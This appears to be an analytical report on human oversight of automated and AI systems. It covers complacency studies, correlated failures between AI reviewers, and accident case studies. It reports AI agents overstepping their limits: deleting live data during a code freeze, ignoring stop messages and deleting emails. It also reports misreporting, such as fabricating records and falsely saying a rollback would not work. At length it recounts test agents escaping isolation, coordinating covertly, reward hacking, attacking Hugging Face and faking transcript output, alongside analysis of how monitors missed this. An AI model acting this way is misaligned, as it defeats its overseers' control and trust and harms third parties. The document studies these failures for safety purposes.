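Sagan modelled shirking, the reduced effort in the refund example, with numbers. In his model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply in the same journal, showed how much the result depends on that assumption. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by a fixed factor for every guard added, trying 0.85 and then 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

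| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard makes the site slightly less safe. Under Bunn's milder assumptions, extra guards keep helping up to a larger number, then add little or do slight harm. Bunn found Sagan's version less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless once there are six. He also noted that no public data showed how strong the effect was. Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but only under the assumptions built into it.

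Bunn added reasons why more people can make each person more effective. Guards are more likely to stay and fight, rather than run away, if they think they can win. A larger force can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, and it can survive one traitor. Bunn read Sagan's argument as a reason to think carefully about numbers, not as evidence that sites should stop hiring.

### How much people relax behind a machine

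*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment that provides real values for h, h′ and a. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for 96 defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects already. The researchers scripted the marks so that the robot made no errors for the first three quarters of the session and then missed five defects.

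The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, so a was about 5%. People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people checking after the robot found 3.30, so h was about 15% and h′ was 34%. Together, the robot and a person would miss about 1.8% of defects (a × h′). If people had missed the same share after the robot as they did alone, that figure would have been 0.8% (a × h).

People were therefore about twice as likely to miss a defect when they worked behind the robot, but the pair still did far better than a person alone. With these values of h and h′, the robot would make inspection worse only if it missed more than 45% of defects. The students who worked behind the robot spent as long on each board as the others and uncovered as much of it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. If so, an employer could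 not detect the problem by timing reviews.

A robot that missed 45% of defects would probably not make people relax so much. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviewed earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. In one study, people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Other studies found that a poor partner can make people try harder.

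This makes backfiring less likely, because people relax most when a check misses little. A check is dangerous when it handles ordinary cases well enough for staff to trust it but misses a particular kind of case, as the retailer's filter does with photographs. A check could also become dangerous if its accuracy fell after staff came to trust it.

Whether the second person sees the first person's findings also matters. Cymek asked people to search noisy images for a hidden letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see earlier marks. When they could, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference from people working alone could be due to chance.

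Pairs did much better than individuals in both experiments. In the last quarter of the second one, individuals found 3.2 of nine targets and pairs found 6.1. But Cymek had scripted the marks that second inspectors saw, and she removed those marks in that quarter, so the result mostly measures the benefit of two separate inspections. In two aviation studies that Cymek reviewed, however, two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

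### What the large comparison of human-AI pairs found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

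In the refund calculation, a check can weaken a reviewer only if it misses more than she does. But in experiments where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. In one of these experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. This is good evidence that a weaker assistant does not usually make a better person perform worse.

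Adding a person to an AI system reduced performance when the AI was better at the task than people were. In a test on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and the combination 69%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, so they could overrule the AI when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

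These experiments used AI systems at least three years old, so the averages are poor guides to what a current model and a reviewer would achieve together. Unlike most oversight work, the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, which gave people little time to grow complacent. An average over all cases is also weak evidence about rare, harmful ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers, so their work is not an independent replication. Only ten of the papers included experiments in which people learned the right answer after each case. Where people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations, although the uncertainty range included zero. Explanations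 without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31. No experiment varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. But it is plausible that feedback helps, because a refund reviewer who never learns which of her approvals were fraudulent can't find out when to distrust the filter.

### When AI writes, reviews and tests the same program

The retailer's programmers could ask one AI model to write a change, another to review it and a third to write the tests. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the closer these three checks come to being one. Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to measure how often they do in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Software standards usually treat a reviewer as independent if it belongs to a separate organisation with its own methods, management and funding. Ghanem objects that two such organisations might license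 the same model, or models trained on much the same public code.

His model gives each task two probabilities: b, the chance that the builder introduces a flaw, and t, the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks in which a flaw escapes is then

average of (b × t) = (average b) × (average t) + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when tasks that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the reviewer. Suppose half of the retailer's programming tasks are easy, with b = 2% and t = 10%, and half are hard, with b = 18% and t = 50%. On average b is 10% and t is 30%, so if the two were independent, flaws would escape in 3% of tasks. Instead they escape in 4.6% (0.1% from the easy half plus 4.5% from the hard half), and the 1.6-point difference is the covariance.

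To estimate this, Ghanem would give the reviewer some flaws that the builder made and some from elsewhere. He would then divide the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's flaws by its miss rate on the others to get ρ (rho). A value of 1 means the builder and reviewer fail independently, and a higher value means they tend to fail together. In the example, the reviewer misses 46% of the builder's flaws and 30% of flaws spread evenly over the tasks, so ρ is about 1.5.

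A reviewer with a high ρ can still be useful, as this one is, since it catches more than half of the builder's flaws. A high ρ can be misleading if the flaws from elsewhere are easier to find, because then even an unrelated reviewer would score above 1. Ghanem's plan to compare several reviewers on the same flaws would help with this problem. He would calculate ρ separately for each kind of flaw and repeat the measurement whenever a model changes.

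Ghanem's central claim is that builder, reviewer and tester fail together when they come from the same kind of model. He calls this a hypothesis and reports no new experiment. The nearest evidence concerns several AI-written programs that perform the same task and vote on the answer.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. They found that programs failed the same tests far more often than chance predicts. For example, if two programs each fail 10 tests out of 100, chance predicts one shared failure. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent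 failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic experiment in which 27 human-written programs had failed together more often than chance predicts. According to Ghanem's summary, the 48 AI-written programs in the new study also shared many failures, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, but voting among three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Both studies suggest that mixing models is worthwhile, but that multiplying their error rates together does not give the combined error rate. Neither study tested a model that reviews another model's code, which the retailer would rely on.

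### When a second checker does help

The best second checker is usually a different kind from the first. A program that compares each refund with the original payment doesn't share a language model's tendencies, so it can catch an overpayment that two models would both approve. Ghanem prefers such fixed-rule tools wherever they exist, although they catch only the faults they were written to find. A second model from another vendor is a weaker substitute because vendors train on much of the same material.

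People are more useful as a second check if they record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes more time, and independent judgements can also produce more false alarms. In one mammography study that Cymek reviewed, hiding the first radiologist's reading from the second led to slightly more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms.

The retailer can also test whether its own reviewer has relaxed too far. It could plant false claims that the fraud check is known to pass, count how many she catches, and pay none of them. About a hundred would be enough to estimate h′ to within ten percentage points. A comparable set of planted claims, reviewed without the fraud check, would give h. If h′ is above h/a, the retailer should remove the check or change how she works with it.

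Even independent checkers will fail together if they apply the same faulty rule. If the refund policy accepts any photograph as proof of damage, the fraud check, a second model and a careful reviewer can all follow it correctly and still approve a refund for a coffee machine that was never broken.

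## How do these gaps cause accidents?

Gaps in supervision contributed to four accidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026. These did fairly little damage, and most of the evidence about them comes from the people and companies involved. Two older accidents, at the stockbroker Knight Capital and in Uber's self-driving car programme, did far more damage, and federal agencies investigated both in detail. None of the six accidents involved an attacker.

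### Limits that existed only as instructions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had written his most important limits in capital letters. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives. It also made up 4,000 user records, which Huang describes as an attempt to cover the damage.

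Lemkin evidently expected the agent to obey the freeze, but no automated control enforced it. The agent could still write to the live database, so the freeze lasted only as long as the agent followed its instructions.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data himself. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that he could restore.

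Tom's Hardware reproduced some of the agent's later explanations, including that it had "panicked instead of thinking". These explanations are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will usually produce a plausible motive when a user asks for one, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Separating the databases probably matters most, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

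Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar accident in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, and that she had come to trust it.

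Yue thought her real inbox might have been too large for the agent. Her explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is that the volume triggered context compaction, in which an agent compresses its record of a long session to make room for new material. Huang says the agent's memory system dropped her instruction to wait. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents.

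Yue saw what was happening and had the authority to stop it. She sent stop messages from her phone, but the agent carried on, and she had to run to her computer to end the program. The limit she had set and her stop messages were both instructions to the agent, so they worked only if it followed them. A control outside the agent, such as one that withdraws its access to the mailbox, would not have had this weakness. Better wording might not have helped much, since Yue had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files before the accident.

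### A role with too many permissions

The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage. Employees also told the newspaper about a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, and one employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

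Amazon disputes much of this. It blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The Stack reports that Amazon said the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder adds that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review their changes. So nobody had kept the role's permissions within the intended limits, and a deletion did not need anyone else's approval.

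The main disagreement is over whether AI made a difference. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error but notes that an AI agent made this one. Neither side has published evidence on whether an engineer with the same role would have chosen to delete the environment, which we would need to know to settle the question. AI plausibly makes excessive permissions more dangerous, because an agent may try any available route to finish its task, while a person can hold a permission for years without thinking of using it. Amazon was also pushing its staff to use the tool, with a goal of 80 percent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

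Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems. This is a sensible fix whichever account is right. The Stack noted, however, that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

### Advice that a person carried out

In March 2026, an AI agent contributed to a data exposure at Meta without touching the data. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report.

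A Meta employee followed flawed advice from an AI agent, and for more than two hours engineers could see large amounts of sensitive data that they were not authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and carried out a security review. It confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

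The engineer presumably expected to see the answer before anyone else did, and the employee seems to have expected it to be correct. Nobody checked the advice before someone acted on it and changed who could see the data. Stricter limits on the agent's access to data would not have prevented this, because a person made the change. Limiting the agent's ability to post would have prevented it, but posting a message looks like one of the safest things an agent can do.

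### Approving each step and approving the result

Huang argues that accidents like these happen because people approve an agent's work at the wrong level. A user asks for a result in ordinary language, and the software then grants or refuses permission for single operations, such as running a command or opening a file. But the harm may come from the combined effect of the operations. Huang imagines a record that lists 47 approvals but doesn't show what the approved operations do together.

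Suppose a customer tells the retailer's refund agent that a $400 blender arrived broken. The agent refunds her, since the amount is below the $500 limit for review. It then sends a replacement, because the rules allow one for broken goods, and tells her not to return the old blender, because the retailer could not resell it. Each step follows a rule, but she now has her $400 back and a new blender. To catch this, a check would have to compare everything she paid with everything she received.

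Huang applies the idea to Replit, AWS and Yue's inbox, but it explains those cases less well than the blender case. Each included a deletion that was dangerous by itself, whether of live records, an environment, or an email without its owner's consent. Software that held every deletion for approval could have prevented all three accidents without evaluating the combined outcome. Huang also treats Yue's instruction as a description of the outcome she wanted, but it mainly restricted single actions. The idea fits Meta's forum accident better, because posting an answer was harmless until someone acted on it.

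One remedy Huang discusses is Google DeepMind's proposal that nobody should give an agent a task unless software can verify the outcome. Some programming tools already ask the user to approve a description of the finished product before the agent writes any code. The retailer could do something similar by stating in one line that no customer should keep both the money and the goods. A tidy inbox is harder to specify in advance. Huang says that an instruction with no specifiable outcome gives the agent a licence instead of a task, which leaves open who is responsible for the result.

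### Four million trades in 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because its controls on individual orders were better than its controls on their total. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's automated router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterward.

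In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on August 1, they activated Power Peg, which sent out orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading.

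Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. Between 8:01 that morning and the 9:30 open, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the accident. This is easier to say in hindsight, since the message referred to a feature that had been out of use for nine years, but 89 minutes was enough time for someone to ask why it was appearing.

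When trading began, Knight's senior staff saw a very large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from, and Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

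Knight had missed an earlier opportunity to fix its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. After the 2012 accident, it agreed to pay $12 million, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, and to hire an independent consultant to review its software and risk controls.

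### The car that left emergency braking to its operator

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

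| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

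Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber's operators trained with dummies that simulated such people, and they routinely encountered real ones on the road.

Uber suppressed braking for the first second of an emergency because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The car would then brake if it could still avoid a collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber relied on the operator to recognise the emergency and brake, but the software gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

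The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

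Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A tablet had made the recording easier, but the NTSB found that cutting the second person still increased the demands on the operator and removed a safeguard. A camera also filmed each operator, but managers rarely watched the videos. The investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's videos before the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On her previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

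Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and programmed the car to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

### Who took the blame?

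The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to someone in the operator's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

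In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's term accurately describes who took the criminal blame, but the operator had more control than it implies. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds and, had she been paying attention, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that she told investigators she had not been looking at a phone. But records showed that her account had streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and Uber dismissed operators for using a phone at the wheel.

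An attentive person could have prevented the crash, but Uber could not count on having one. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that even motivated people cannot watch an uneventful process closely for long, and the NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber's own occasional video checks had also caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

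The operator deserved some of the blame, because watching television is much worse than a lapse of attention. But none of the other people involved faced charges, whether they had removed the second operator, failed to watch the videos, or designed a car that would not brake in an emergency it could not avoid. Arizona did suspend the company's permission to test, and the company closed its Tempe operation.

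Amazon's phrase "user error" could have a similar effect. Amazon has not said who configured the engineer's role. If someone else did, the phrase blames the engineer for that person's mistake. People can also blame the software, which cannot be held accountable. In their headlines about the Meta accident, The Information blamed a "rogue AI agent" and ITPro pointed to an engineer who had trusted one. Neither headline mentioned whoever had made it possible for the agent to post without approval.

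## Why did earlier warnings not stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier, and its monitoring tools had since raised two alerts, both of which staff investigated. But the people who understood parts of the problem did not think it serious enough to end the tests, or what they knew did not reach the managers responsible for responding to incidents.

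Almost everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. The dates below follow its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the intrusion.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | Days before the intrusion began | Days before OpenAI linked it to its agents | What failed |
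|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | 46 | 55 | Escalation |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to the message board | 14 | 23 | Interpretation, perhaps authority |
| July 5 | Responders find a serious compromise of a shared service | 6 | 15 | Escalation, then interpretation |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents break into Hugging Face | 0 | 9 | Detection |
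| July 19 | An alert leads staff to stop the tests | – | 1 | None, but the intrusion was over |

The figures for May 26 are approximate, because OpenAI says only that the team noticed the activity around that date.

### A broken rule in May

Since May 12, agents in training runs had been leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. By May 26, some had also reached the internet from runs where OpenAI had forbidden internet access. An internal team saw signs of both.

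People could tell that a limit had failed without foreseeing an attack. Yet on July 5 the incident response leaders still did not know that the message board existed. OpenAI's report does not explain what happened to the team's observation before then. The team may have reported it to someone who did nothing, or assumed that others were dealing with it. If the team members thought the observation was unimportant, they misjudged it as well as failing to escalate it.

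A missed warning can do more harm during training than during ordinary use, because the model is still learning. OpenAI later found that agents probed the systems around them more and more over one training run, and that some earned rewards this way. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. The agents that set up a new message board in July ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed. Stopping the runs in May might have produced a better-behaved model, though a trend within one run cannot prove it.

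### Traced in June and left running

On June 27 a security tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network by way of the same shared service. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

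The responders knew most of the technical facts, although they missed that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. They seem to have misjudged what those facts meant. OpenAI does not explain why, but ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the responders may have thought signs of an attack showed the test working as intended.

It is also unclear who could have stopped the run. The word "advised" suggests the decision was someone else's, and OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending such activity. OpenAI's on-call staff may have had more power than the retailer's on-call engineer, who could not stop the faulty refunds, but they recommended against using that power.

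### A quick repair and a restart

Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and it stopped working. After an alert the next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. On July 6 they reported the flaw behind the compromise to the software's maker.

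This was a fast and competent response to a security flaw. But the leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been communicating, so they had no reason to ask whether the agents would cooperate to get around the repair. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and within 16 hours they had a new message board.

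Some OpenAI staff already had the missing information. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had come across it eight days before the July repair. OpenAI's report does not identify who approved the restart or describe what that person knew. Knight Capital made a similar mistake with its narrow repair after its 2011 loss.

### The intrusion that OpenAI did not see

WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's blog, argues that the attack was not too fast to stop and that people failed to control the agents. The dates support this for the days before the break-in, because the agents had internet access for more than three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. Once inside, however, the agents went from running code in one part of those systems to administrative access across several in under 13 hours.

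OpenAI's report mentions no alert about the intrusion while it was happening. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not yet know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its own role because agents also attacked its systems. At 12:03 on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and in the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool, so one intrusion could have threatened both OpenAI's systems and the software that monitored them.

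On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the connection to OpenAI would probably have emerged even if the agents had left OpenAI alone. That might have taken longer, and the tests would have kept running in the meantime.

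### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

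OpenAI's technical report says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. An outside investigation describes a stranger motive. For that investigation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

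Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

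The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes the agents' worries about the scorer. Both suggest that the test's design was part of the problem. Removing every task that no model had solved would have left out tasks that a test of new abilities needs. OpenAI could have kept those tasks and given agents credit for reporting that a task seemed impossible, which would have given them another way to finish. OpenAI says it is now expanding this kind of training.

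### Why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning

A network alert can show that an agent is scanning a system but gives little indication of why. The agents' reasoning was more informative. Before acting, models like these work through a problem in text called a chain of thought. A second model can read this text and flag signs of cheating or rule-breaking. One agent wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". The agent paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

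OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but they did not cover the July tests. It had used them mainly on its internal coding agents. It had also monitored many of its training runs, but does not say whether these included the May runs.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards during these tests. It needed to know what the models could do before deciding how to protect its products, and a filter that refuses dangerous requests would have hidden this. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads and reports, because such a monitor does not change the score. OpenAI may have thought monitoring was unnecessary because it expected the isolated environment to contain the models. If so, the gap resembles the one that left the retailer's photographs unchecked.

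### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have prevented the intrusion?

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but the claim is retrospective and comes from the company whose safeguards failed. When OpenAI reviewed the old runs, it tuned its monitor to better find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It does not say how much of that improvement is in the monitor it now uses. A monitor tuned to detect a known incident will usually detect it, so that success is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a different one.

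OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues report that the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents would produce 200 false alarms. On July 8, the first few agents to misbehave could have been hard to pick out among them. The false alarms would matter little by July 11, when hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face. The monitor would also have to distinguish an agent that attacks its assigned target, as the test requires, from one that attacks the systems around it.

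A model reading transcripts may also describe them inaccurately. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read theirs. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong quoted a footnote about one such failure. An agent under test had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI that summarised the episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second AI, asked to check the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either AI had done this on purpose. According to the same reader, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the investigation, estimates that this model also accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident.

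The sources also differ on whether the agents could falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained output that an agent had faked. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. These claims could both be true if the monitors and the investigators used different records. The faked passages were small tests and easy to notice, so they probably would not have defeated a monitor in July, but that gives little reason for confidence about later models.

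A perfectly working monitor would have given OpenAI an extra day's warning, but OpenAI had already received an alert in June, 14 days before the intrusion. Responders investigated that alert and left the test running. An earlier page would have prevented the break-in only if the person who received it had decided differently. Reading the agents' plans might have changed that decision, because one agent wrote of "attacking third-party HF", which is much harder to mistake for a normal test than a network scan is. OpenAI now requires responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly rule out a real problem.

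### What the outside investigation could check

The METR and Redwood investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it does not test OpenAI's account of its own staff. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the team's observation in May, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how OpenAI investigated the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, including the one about paging.

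OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. One reader on LessWrong wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because investigators who displease OpenAI risk losing access next time. Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what they note in the text. OpenAI also invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had assembled the data and run more experiments, and once to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

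The criticism is more convincing about the scope than about the findings. The report describes 700 of the company's agents attacking another company, so the company does not seem to have softened it much. But the investigators were never able to examine why staff left the tests running. The reader who denied that the report was independent also asked for the kind of access that the NTSB has. After Uber's crash, the NTSB examined managers' decisions as well as the car's software.

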